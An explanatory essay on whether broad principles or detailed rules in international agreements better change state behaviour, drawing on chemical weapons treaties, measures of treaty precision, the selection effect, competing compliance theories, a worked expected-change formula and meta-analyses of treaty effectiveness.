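# Do broad principles or detailed rules in international agreements change state behaviour more?

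## What counts as a broad or a detailed agreement, and how it is measured

International agreements are texts that states adopt together to set out how they will treat one another or their own people, or deal with a shared problem. Many are treaties, which legally bind the states that accept them. Others are declarations, recommendations or codes, which guide governments without binding them. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, put the number of treaties in effect at about 3,000 among groups of states and 27,000 between pairs. Agreements vary widely in detail. Some set an aim in a paragraph and leave the rest to governments, while others run to hundreds of pages of duties, definitions and deadlines. Scholars have disagreed for decades about which kind changes state behaviour more.

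Chemical weapons treaties range from broad to very detailed. The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, which diplomats signed in Geneva in June 1925, is 346 words long, and most of those words are preamble and formalities. The ban itself is one sentence. It prohibits the use in war of the weapons described in the preamble, which are "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and "all analogous" liquids, materials and devices, and it adds bacteriological warfare. The protocol does not list substances, define a gas or provide for inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is about 200 pages long. It contains schedules of chemicals and procedures for inspecting factories, and its definition of a chemical plant even mentions the analytical laboratory and the first-aid section. Weapons that the drafters had not foreseen later appeared under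 both treaties, with very different results.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains both broad and detailed clauses. Its definition of a toxic chemical covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin, which is about as broad as the wording of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Its schedules identify which chemicals fall under the inspection rules. "Broad" and "detailed" are therefore rough labels for a whole treaty and often fit a single clause better.

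### Obligation, precision and delegation

Most researchers take their terms from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which separates three properties of international rules. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the states that accept it, so other states can make legal claims and seek remedies after a breach. Precision means that a rule clearly defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids, which leaves less room for reasonable people to read it differently. Delegation means that states have authorised a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes about them. Each property is a matter of degree and can be high while the others are low.

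An agreement's precision is separate from whether it is legally binding, though people often assume that "hard" law is exact and "soft" law is vague. Two invented clauses illustrate the difference. "The parties shall substantially reduce their emissions" is a binding duty, but nobody can tell whether a cut of 5 per cent satisfies it. "The parties will aim to reduce their emissions by 20 per cent by 2035" creates no legal duty, yet a government that manages 5 per cent has clearly fallen short.

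Real agreements show most of the possible combinations of binding force, precision and delegation. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is binding, but its Article VI commits the parties only "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement required governments to "provide for high labor standards", without setting a figure. Agenda 21, an action plan from the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, has no binding force but sets out elaborate norms on a long list of subjects. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite exact, but the parties delegated almost no authority to anyone else.

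Delegation also changes the effect of loose wording. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, prohibited, in broad terms, agreements between firms that distort competition. But the treaty came with a court, whose rulings, together with later regulations, developed that prohibition into a detailed body of law. Most areas of international relations have no such court, so states interpret the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Abbott and colleagues use the lawyers' distinction between rules and standards. The legislature decides in advance what violates a rule such as "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", but leaves a judge who knows the facts to decide what violates a standard such as "Do not drive recklessly".

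Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance and how demanding a rule is out of their definitions. If "highly legalised" already meant that states obey, nobody could ask whether legalisation makes them obey. Later researchers use "depth" for how far an agreement requires states to go beyond what they would have done anyway. Exact rules can be undemanding. In an example the paper credits to the legal scholar Fred Schauer, drivers normally do 50 miles per hour on a road. A limit of 55 changes nothing, but a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40 if they take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below normal.

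### Generality and vagueness

Imprecision has two components, generality (how broad a category is) and vagueness (how unclear its boundaries are). Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, borrows this distinction from linguistics. Ordinary talk of "broad principles" doesn't separate the two.

The standard example is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. "Vehicle" is a general word that covers cars, lorries and horse-drawn carriages. Canfil imagines a park in 1885 whose rule bans only horse-drawn carriages. The rule is narrow and clear, and it works for about a year, until the first "horseless carriage" appears and its driver can argue that the rule doesn't apply. A rule against vehicles would have covered the car even if nobody had foreseen cars when writing it.

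Now suppose the sign forbids "inappropriate vehicles". The added word makes the edges of the category uncertain without widening it. A park keeper and a motorist could reasonably disagree about whether a small, quiet car is inappropriate, but they would settle more quickly whether it is a vehicle.

Breadth and vagueness often occur together. "Vehicle" is broad, and it is also vague because it is not obvious whether a pram counts. But a rule can have one property without the other. "Nothing with an engine" is broad and fairly precise, while "no unreasonably large horse-drawn carriages" is narrow and vague. The same is true of treaty terms. "All poisonous gases" is broader than "sarin", but a chemist could apply either. "Appropriate measures" is vague even if the drafters had only a few measures in mind.

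Much of the dispute over broad principles depends on whether people mean vague or general wording. Critics who say that principles let governments do as they please are usually thinking of vague phrases like "appropriate measures", while defenders who say that principles last longer than lists may be thinking of general ones like "all analogous materials". Both could be right. Canfil holds that generality tends to lead interpreters to agree, while vagueness leads them to disagree. Most available measures score a text simply as "imprecise", so they may be averaging two opposite effects.

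### How researchers score precision

Early studies measured an agreement's detail by its length. Length is a poor measure because a long treaty may just cover many subjects. The usual alternative is to have trained people read the text and grade how detailed it is.

The best-known example is the Continent of International Law project, led by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, by Koremenos and Hong, used the project's random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. Two coders graded each agreement independently, and the team settled disagreements by rereading the text together. Most coders had first completed nine to twelve months of course-based training. The table gives the percentage of agreements in each grade.

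| Issue area | Very vague | Somewhat vague | Somewhat precise | Very precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0 | 2 | 62 | 36 |
| Environment | 2 | 28 | 49 | 21 |
| Human rights | 7 | 32 | 46 | 15 |
| Security | 2 | 17 | 45 | 36 |
| All | 2 | 15 | 53 | 30 |

Most agreements fall on the precise side, contrary to a common picture of international law as a collection of fine but vague phrases. Human rights is the vaguest field, with 39 per cent of its agreements coded as somewhat or very vague, compared with 2 per cent in economics. The coders were consistent on the whole, disagreeing on about 4 per cent of the 375 fixed-answer questions for a typical agreement. But many of those questions were simple yes-or-no items about procedure, so the figure does not show how often two coders disagreed over whether a text was "somewhat vague" or "somewhat precise".

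Researchers who study environmental agreements often use a simpler check, which is whether the agreement contains numerical targets or quotas. Anyone can repeat this check and get the same result, but the result is only a yes or no. The check is also of little use in fields where treaties rarely contain numbers, since a treaty against torture, for example, can be exact without a quota.

A third approach, the dictionary-based measure of imprecision (DIMI), uses a computer to calculate the share of a treaty's sentences that contain at least one word from a list of vague terms. A search of 473 scholarly articles on legalisation produced the first seven words, which experts treat as signs of deliberate looseness: "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". Synonyms from a thesaurus brought the list to 54. One listed word is enough to count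 the whole sentence as vague, because linguists argue that a vague term makes everything around it vague. The score runs from zero, when no sentence contains a listed word, to one, when every sentence does.

DIMI's designers applied it to the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, which contain almost 20,000 sentences. The mean score was 9.3 per cent. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) scored highest, at 23.4 per cent. Its founding text is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War settlement that the two blocs argued over for more than two years. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had the lowest score, zero.

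ASEAN's score shows that DIMI detects one form of vagueness but not generality. The five founding governments set up ASEAN in 1967 with a short declaration, and took care that the association would not develop too quickly. The declaration's aims, such as faster economic growth and regional peace, are so general that it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly breach them. But it contains none of the 54 words, so DIMI scores it as perfectly precise. DIMI's designers accept that ASEAN is a loose arrangement in other respects, and say that they set out to measure only ambiguous language. That is a fair defence of the tool, but a low score does not mean that an agreement is detailed.

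The measure has other limits. Its list leaves out phrases such as "good faith", on which the disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies heavily. Every sentence counts equally, whether it concerns the use of force or the date of the annual meeting. For practical reasons, the designers also left out annexes, such as the one containing the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals.

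Different methods can give opposite results for the same agreement. Abbott and colleagues' table of examples lists the Helsinki Final Act under high precision and low obligation, though their text calls it moderately precise. On DIMI, it is the least precise of the 76 founding documents.

Scholars have split in the same way over the European Union. Abbott and colleagues placed most of the law of the European Community, its forerunner, in their top category, with high marks for precision. Liesbet Hooghe and colleagues (2019) called the EU an organisation with "studied imprecision". Part of the disagreement is probably over which documents to read. The regulations and case law contain very exact rules, while the founding treaties contain many open phrases that institutions were meant to fill in later. Abbott and colleagues gave the original competition articles a low mark. So when a study reports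 that precise agreements do better or worse, it matters a good deal which documents it scored, and how.

### From adoption to behaviour

Measuring a treaty's effect takes as much care as measuring how detailed it is, because a treaty passes through several stages before it changes anything in practice, and different studies measure different stages.

First, negotiators adopt a text. Researchers can then record only the wording and which states supported it. Governments next sign the treaty to show that they intend to join. Signatures are easy to count but require little of a government. The treaty binds a state only after ratification, the formal act of acceptance, which in most countries needs a vote in the legislature. Ratification can come long after signature. The United States was one of the principal framers of the Geneva Protocol but ratified it only half a century later, after the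 treaty had stalled in the Senate.

Ratification is convenient to study because it leaves a dated public record, as do reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from particular provisions. Many researchers estimate a treaty's effect by comparing states that ratified it with states that did not. Simmons points out that this can understate the treaty's influence, since a norm may also spread to governments that never ratified. Non-binding instruments are not ratified, so a government that endorses one can move straight to putting its content into national law or policy, a step known as domestic uptake.

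For most treaties the next step is national law, which is harder to count. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to pass legislation, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees it, reports on progress every year. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 parties had reported some implementing legislation by July 2025, but only 130, or 67 per cent, had laws covering all of what it calls the initial measures. These are the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no declarable chemical plants, and they include definitions, prohibitions, penalties, controls on listed chemicals and a national authority to run the system. Practically every party had set up the authority, including most of those that still lacked some of the laws.

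Even these figures depend on what governments choose to report. In 2025, 136 parties answered the questionnaire, and the OPCW generally carried over the previous entry for the rest. Nine of the 27 parties with no reported legislation replied. Some governments described less complete laws than they had in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping in the ministries. Changes in the data can therefore reflect poor records or staff turnover rather than changes in the law.

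The next measure after national law is enforcement. The usual evidence is inspections, prosecutions, fines and budgets, which are hard to interpret because a country with no prosecutions may have no offenders or no interest in finding them. The last measure is behaviour itself, meaning whether anyone still makes the weapon, employs the child or dumps the waste. Most people care about behaviour, but researchers observe it least well. For example, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but AP reported that in July 2026 the OPCW's executive council was still approving plans to destroy part of a recently declared Syrian stockpile, including materials for making a nerve agent.

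The implementation gap is the difference between what a state has accepted or enacted and what happens in practice. Because of this gap, success at one stage does not establish success at another. A vague treaty may be ratified quickly because it requires little, and a detailed one may lead to model statutes that inspectors never apply.

### The selection effect

Suppose a hundred states negotiate a ban on dumping waste at sea. The sixty that stopped dumping years ago ratify it at once, and the forty that still dump stay out. A year later, all the parties comply with the ban and none of the other states do. Comparing the two groups makes the ban look very effective, even though no state has changed its behaviour.

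The selection effect means crediting an agreement with behaviour that led states to join it. Simmons considers it a serious difficulty for almost all research on treaties. When ratification takes real political effort, the governments willing to make that effort tend to be those that already intend to comply, so ratification predicts compliance without explaining it.

Selection also affects wording, since negotiators do not choose how precise to be at random, and this may be the worse problem when comparing broad and detailed agreements. When the members of the Organization of American States drafted a right to life for the American Convention on Human Rights, 12 of the 23 permitted abortion in certain cases. The drafters wrote that the law shall protect this right "in general, from the moment of conception". Koremenos and Hong read "in general" as deliberately loose, so that every government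 could defend the text at home. If abortion laws in the region continued to differ, it would be odd to attribute that to the phrase, since it was included because the laws already differed.

How precisely an agreement is worded depends partly on the problem it addresses. If an arms control treaty required two rivals only to "reduce ballistic weapons", the side that reduced more would be worse off than with no treaty, so the parties insist on numbers. A treaty against child labour can still be worthwhile when states disagree somewhat over whether childhood ends at 15 or 18, because each state prefers a partial improvement elsewhere to none. Once Koremenos and Hong accounted for the underlying problem and the number of parties, human rights agreements were essentially no vaguer than others. This result depends on their judgement of what problem each agreement was meant to solve, which they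 inferred from its substantive goals and background research. Still, it suggests that much of the contrast in the table above comes from the problems that states were trying to solve.

The resulting bias can run either way. If negotiators write exact duties where everyone already behaves well, detailed treaties will seem to work better than they do. If they save exact duties for cases where the temptation to cheat is strongest, as with weapons, detailed treaties may show more violations than vague ones and still do more good. Simmons calls the statistical methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect", and each involves trade-offs.

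## Why theories disagree about precision

Theories of compliance try to explain how the wording of an agreement could change what a government does. They reach opposite conclusions about precision, mainly because they focus on different stages of the process, from negotiating the agreement to changing how factories or fishing fleets operate.

### Arguments for exact terms

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assumed that governments usually mean to keep their treaties. They thought open defiance was rare, and attributed many apparent violations to unclear wording, a shortage of money or skilled officials, and the time that large social changes take. They argued that wording is unclear when drafters did not foresee a case, or foresaw it but covered a disagreement with a phrase that each side could read its own way. A government that wants to do something the treaty might forbid can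 then have its lawyers find a defensible reading that permits it, while other parties read the text differently and allege a breach. More exact wording would leave fewer defensible readings, and so lead to fewer acts of this kind.

During the Cold War, both superpowers tested the limits of imprecise terms in arms control agreements. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles allowed early-warning radars only "along the periphery" of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and eventually admitted that this one broke the treaty. Some observers thought that American silence over the earlier radars had encouraged it to do so. The United States, for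 its part, had promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that hindered the checking of missile numbers, yet it put opaque shelters over its silos while modifying them. The next agreement, SALT II, explicitly addressed silo shelters.

The argument fails if governments break rules on purpose. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, pointed to the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s. The treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", which caused real trouble over Japan's Pacific islands. But Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent, which is too much to explain by a misreading of the treaty. Downs and his colleagues also found that few parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, blamed confusion for Europe's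 subsidies on wheat flour and pasta. Pressure from domestic lobbies explained such violations much better.

Exact wording might still restrain a government that would like to cheat. Simmons argues that precision makes it harder to deny a violation plausibly, because it leaves fewer reasonable readings of the rule. Other governments and the violator's own voters can therefore agree that it broke the rule, which makes them readier to retaliate, withhold trust or vote it out. If the government expects this, it complies. The political scientist James Morrow has applied similar reasoning to the laws of war, where clear rules help each army tell which enemy acts justify a response and how far the response may go.

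This reasoning holds only if somebody observes the conduct and cares enough to respond. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit until 1978, when governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. Inspectors can see these tanks in port, but hardly anyone sees a discharge in mid-ocean. Port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance with the equipment rule was almost perfect. Both rules were clear enough to follow, so clarity cannot explain the difference in compliance.

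People must also regard breaking a treaty as worse than breaking an ordinary promise. Survey experiments by Michael Tomz, another political scientist, support this: respondents opposed a policy more often after learning that it violated international law. Simmons warns that survey opinions do not easily become electoral pressure. Vague treaties can also limit denial in another way. As Koremenos and Hong note, imprecise treaties usually delegate more authority, and a court or committee can then rule out the more convenient readings.

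The legal scholar Thomas Franck instead linked clarity to legitimacy. His book *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) tried to explain why states obey rules when nobody will punish them. According to the summary in Simmons's *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998), Franck argued that governments feel drawn to follow a rule they regard as legitimate, and that its legitimacy depends partly on how well it communicates what it requires. He called this clarity "determinacy". Chayes and Chayes' account of government offices suggests how this might work from day to day. Officials treat a treaty rule as routine, and colleagues who dislike it usually argue about its meaning, because anyone who proposes an outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". If the text is exact, they can't dispute its meaning and have to argue for a violation instead.

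But clarity does not make people accept a rule they think is unfair, and it may even make the unfairness more obvious. Other scholars attribute a rule's pull on states to its content. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that bans on bodily harm to vulnerable people and on unequal legal opportunity win acceptance across cultures because they match widely shared ideas of human dignity. On that view, a simple ban on torture could influence governments more than a detailed rule on customs forms. Franck's theory is also hard to test, because researchers have to measure legitimacy separately from compliance.

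### Arguments for broad terms

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, looked at an earlier stage, when states are still deciding whether to agree. To adopt exact, binding terms, states must settle every disagreement in advance and accept consequences they cannot yet foresee. With looser terms, they can leave some issues open, agree sooner, give up less freedom, bring in governments with different aims, and revise the arrangement as they learn.

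Vague wording can make an agreement easier to negotiate, but the parties may have to argue later about what they agreed. According to Simmons, states prefer hard wording when they want to avoid difficult dealings in future, and soft wording when the negotiation itself is difficult. The argument for vague wording fails if nobody returns to the open questions, or if governments agree quickly only because they have promised nothing. "Soft" in Abbott and Snidal's sense also covers weak obligation and weak delegation, so the success of a soft text need not count in favour of vague wording.

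Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, made a related argument about domestic law. Rules take more effort to write, because lawmakers have to work through each kind of case in advance. Standards take more effort to apply, because people, and later a judge, have to work through each case as it arises. If an exact rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one hour to apply each time, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and ten to apply, the totals are equal after 100 cases. After 1,000 cases, the rule has taken 2,000 hours and the standard 10,100.

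By this reasoning, exact rules suit similar events that recur constantly, such as airliners landing at foreign airports. Broad standards are better for rare and varied events, because drafters of exact rules would spend most of their effort on cases that never arise. But Kaplow assumes that a judge will decide what a standard requires. Without one, each government may apply its own interpretation indefinitely. Chayes and Chayes attached a similar condition when they defended broad wording, which they thought could work better than detailed regulation given "some confidence in those who are to apply the rules".

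The Australian scholar John Braithwaite questioned whether exact rules make the law more certain. In *Rules and principles* (2002) and *Making tax law more certain* (2003), he accepted that they do where the regulated activity is simple and stable. But he argued that in complex and changing fields, lawmakers keep adding rules to catch new practices. Each new rule creates gaps and overlaps with the others, well-advised people arrange their affairs to fit the gaps, and lawmakers respond with more rules. Eventually nobody can predict what the whole body of law will allow, although each rule looks clear by itself.

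Chayes and Chayes saw the same danger in treaties and drew a comparison with the American tax code, which only a small circle of experts can understand or manipulate. Even a clear rule, such as GATT's ban on import quotas, can lead states to look for ways around it. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers devised a "voluntary restraint agreement", under which private Japanese producers limited their own sales. The United States had imposed no official quota, so whether it had broken the rule was open to argument.

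Braithwaite proposes that tax law make a few overarching principles binding, including a general one against avoidance, and add rules that help people apply them. If a rule conflicts with a principle, the principle prevails. A principle against avoidance covers schemes that nobody has invented yet, so the proposal supports what Canfil calls generality, but it gives little support to vague wording such as "appropriate measures". It also depends on someone having the authority to decide when a scheme breaches the principle. Tax authorities and courts can do that, but rival states without a tribunal may simply accuse each other of breaches.

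### Exact terms can also mobilise opponents

A government that promises to "lower barriers to trade" leaves a shoe manufacturer unsure whether the promise affects shoes. A schedule that cuts the tariff on leather footwear from 20 per cent to 5 per cent over four years removes the doubt. Goldstein and Martin (2000), in *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics*, argued that this certainty can work against the agreement. The manufacturer now knows what it will lose and when, so it has a strong reason to organise with others who will lose and lobby against ratification or compliance. Shoppers would each save only a little on shoes, so they have hardly any reason to organise in support, and the government backs down.

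Exporters can also learn from exact terms what they would gain, and lobby for the agreement, so the outcome depends on which side is larger or better organised. In Xinyuan Dai's theory of compliance, which Simmons also reviews, information has the opposite effect, because news about a government's record helps voters punish it for breaking an agreement they favour. Both theories could be right about different subjects. Losses from trade agreements often fall on a few groups, whereas a ban on dumping toxic waste near cities benefits many people. Goldstein and Martin's mechanism also fits Downs and colleagues' finding that domestic interest groups caused many GATT violations, although those groups might have lobbied just as hard under looser wording.

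### High compliance may mean low ambition

Downs and colleagues mainly objected to treating a good compliance record as evidence that treaties work. They imagined a school board member who has cut the budget for orchestra rehearsals. She attends concerts in her own district and in a district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

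A model of a tariff agreement illustrates the reasoning. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut them, but each gains more for a while by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. The only deterrent is the partner's threat to bring back high tariffs. With the values chosen for the model, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Governments that dislike punishing each other will therefore sign shallow agreements and comply with them.

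An agreement can set exact limits and still require little change from states. SALT II set detailed limits on launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Members of the international whaling agreement fully observed its quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* highlights the baseline year from which states measure their cuts in pollution treaties. If emissions have already fallen by 15 per cent since that year, a promised cut of 20 per cent requires only a small further reduction.

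The objection does not show that deep agreements always need punishment, since a country may have no wish to cheat, or a new technology may make compliance easy. Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Their measure of depth is crude, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without the treaty. Still, anyone comparing broad and detailed agreements needs some estimate of depth, because a simple count of violations makes whichever treaty is easier to keep look more effective.

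### Depth, membership and later deepening

An agreement that demands a lot may attract few members. Downs and colleagues suggested that a small group of committed states could set a high standard and enforce it, while a larger group would have to settle for less. This might explain why many deeply cooperative arrangements have few members. They said they did not know whether states face this trade-off, and later statistical work has tried to test it.

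Chayes and Chayes were more hopeful about agreements that start with modest duties. Such agreements can include states that lack the money or officials to meet strict ones. Regular meetings and shared research then teach the parties more about the problem and may change what governments think their interests are. As the parties gain experience, they add stricter duties, as they did after the first ozone treaty. On this view, a researcher who judges the first agreement after two years may call it useless shortly before it starts to change what states do.

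Agreements did deepen in trade and in the European Union, but Downs and colleagues observed that enforcement grew as they did. GATT's members had authorised retaliation only once in its history. When governments agreed to more demanding rules in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, under which an injured state could retaliate unless every member objected. A shallow agreement may therefore need more than time to become a deep one. The parties can also stop at the first stage, especially if signing a statement of principle relieves public pressure to do more.

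### Four factors in one calculation

These arguments are easier to compare when each applies to a separate part of one calculation. For a single country:

Expected change = P(joins) × P(law changes, if it joins) × P(practice changes, if law does) × size of change

P means probability. The size of change is how far behaviour moves when everything else has gone well, measured in a unit that suits the subject, such as the percentage fall in a pollutant. All four factors include only the difference from what would have happened anyway, so passing a law the country was already planning adds nothing. The figures in the table are invented.

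| | Joins | Law changes | Practice changes | Size of change | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad text | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 | 1.08 |
| Detailed text | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 30 | 4.2 |

The detailed text is worth almost four times as much as the broad one, even though the country is less than half as likely to join. Once the country has joined, the detailed text is worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 30 = 10.5, so it falls behind the broad text's 1.08 only if the chance of joining drops below about 0.10.

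Most of the detailed text's lead over the broad text, 4.2 against 1.08, comes from depth (how much change it asks for) rather than detail. If it asked for a change of only 10, as the broad text does, its expected change would be 1.4, only slightly more than 1.08. It would fall behind the broad text if the chance of joining dropped below about 0.31.

Scholars can disagree about whether precision "works" and each be right about the factor they study. Abbott and Snidal address the chance that a state will join. Kaplow partly does too, since costly drafting can prevent a text from appearing at all, but he also considers practice, where people have to apply the text. In Goldstein and Martin's account, opponents can stop a country from joining or block the law afterwards. Chayes and Chayes, Franck and Simmons mainly ask whether a state's law and practice follow once it has accepted a duty. Braithwaite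 discusses practice in fields where people search for loopholes. Downs and colleagues focus on the size of the change, and add that larger changes are harder to secure in practice without enforcement.

The same arithmetic applies to starting with a broad text and following it with a detailed one. Suppose that several years under the broad text would raise the chance of the country joining the later detailed one from 0.4 to 0.8. The detailed text would then be worth 8.4. Leaving aside any harm done during the wait, starting broad is better than proposing the detailed text at once if the chance that the later text ever appears is above about 43 per cent.

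Forecasters can use the formula for a planned agreement, including one on AI, but they should calculate the change for each country and then add the results, rather than multiply averages across countries. For example, one country might be certain to join but have nothing to change, while another would change by 60 but is certain to stay out. If the two middle factors are 1, the average chance of joining is 0.5 and the average size is 30, which suggests a change of 15 per country when the true figure is zero. Selection produces this pattern whenever the states with most to change are the least willing to join.

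The formula also assumes that practice changes through law, but a government can stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without passing a statute, because only governments carry out such tests. The formula also leaves out cases in which a government moves officials and money from an agreement's loosely worded tasks to its firmly worded ones.

Finally, it leaves out influence on states that never join. Outsiders may copy a standard, or their exporters may have to meet it to sell abroad. In 1993, Chayes and Chayes listed Argentina, Brazil and South Africa as prominent outsiders to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that had recently joined it or announced that they would comply with its norms. A country that made such an announcement without joining would score zero on the first factor, and therefore zero overall, however much the treaty had changed its policy.

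## Statistical studies across many treaties

Researchers have estimated parts of this calculation by comparing many treaties at once. The widest comparison so far, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, examined whether treaties have their intended effects. Steven Hoffman, who directs the Global Strategy Lab at York University in Canada, led the work for ten years. By his account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work*, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. They then ran a meta-analysis of the 82 stronger studies, combining their results into one average.

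### Whether treaties work at all

The team found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In a policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman say the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child has the worst record. Studies linked it to poorer human rights practices and more child labour, and found no gain in health. But nearly every country joined the convention within a few years of its adoption in 1989, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members and have to rely on small differences in when countries joined.

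Poirier and Hoffman allow that "no measurable effect" could mean either that the treaties failed or that nobody has studied them well enough to detect a success. Their method of averaging adds to the uncertainty. The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so Poirier and Hoffman converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). If one study finds a 1 per cent fall in a pollutant with a standard error of 0.25, and another finds a 10 per cent fall with a standard error of 5, their Z-statistics are 4 and 2, so the smaller effect gets the higher score. An average of such scores indicates how reliably studies detect an effect, but is a much weaker guide to how far behaviour changed.

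The team also tested four features of treaty design: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures, and enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with larger effects. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside those two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

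That advice rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental ones. None of the other 28 did. The result for enforcement outside trade and finance therefore depends on two environmental treaties, and applying it to human rights or arms control is extrapolation. The team evidently did not count a court by itself as enforcement, since those 28 treaties include the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court issues binding judgments.

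Precision was not among the four features, so the review cannot show whether broad or detailed treaties work better. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan the team published beforehand, proposed comparisons by policy field, enforcement, type of outcome, number of countries and study design. The success of trade treaties does not show that precision works, even though economic agreements are seldom vague. Koremenos and Hong's coders rated security agreements "very precise" just as often as economic ones, and Hoffman's team found no measurable effect in the security field. Trade treaties also differ from the rest in how often they carry penalties, who negotiates them and how easy their results are to count.

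The number of negotiators may indirectly affect a treaty's wording. Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not, and effects seemed to shrink as the forum grew. Mathieu Poirier told the magazine Nautilus that groups of fewer than about five countries seemed to do better, and suggested that small groups may already think alike. The policy brief offers another explanation, that large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. If so, weaker provisions account for some of the effect of forum size, but the team would have had to code the treaty texts to find out.

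The review also found the largest effects when researchers measured from the date of signature. Effects were much smaller when measured from ratification and absent when measured from entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier take this to mean that negotiating and signing a treaty changes attitudes more than the legal process that follows. But this could be a selection effect, if governments sign because they have just decided to change their policy.

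Even in trade, the evidence is mixed. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a meta-analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, found a positive effect on average, although individual estimates differ in size and even direction. *Big Treaties, Small Effects*, by Hicks and a co-author, cites research in which the tariff agreements under GATT and the WTO cut duties on many goods without increasing total trade among the members. A tariff schedule is about as exact as a treaty can be, so governments can follow exact rules and still not get the result they wanted.

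Drabek and Iwasaki ran a similar check on treaties that protect foreign investors, using 1,099 estimates from 41 studies. At first, every type of agreement seemed to attract investment. After they allowed for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print studies that find an effect), they no longer found a genuine effect for investment treaties among more than two states. Hoffman's team excluded treaties between two states, so their good result for finance may be weakest for the investment treaties they included.

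### Numerical targets and membership

Other researchers coded the treaty texts, but most studied ratification rather than behaviour. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. The counts ranged from 1 to 180. They recorded whether each text contained quantified targets, monitoring, enforcement, help for poorer members and several other features, and controlled for the type of environmental problem.

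Their model, a negative binomial regression, is a standard tool for counts that vary widely. In simplified form:

Expected ratifications = years open × e^(constant + sum of the coefficients for the treaty's features)

Each feature therefore multiplies the expected number of ratifications. The coefficient for quantified targets was −0.356, and e^(−0.356) is 0.70, so treaties with targets had 30 per cent fewer ratifications than similar treaties without them. The table gives the main results, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

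| Feature of the treaty | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in ratifications | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −0.356 (0.160) | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | 0.056 (0.154) | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | 0.058 (0.157) | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | 0.254 (0.125) | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance to all members | 0.583 (0.199) | +79% | +21% to +165% |
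| Assistance to developing countries | 2.012 (0.246) | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −0.421 (0.200) | −34% | −56% to −3% |

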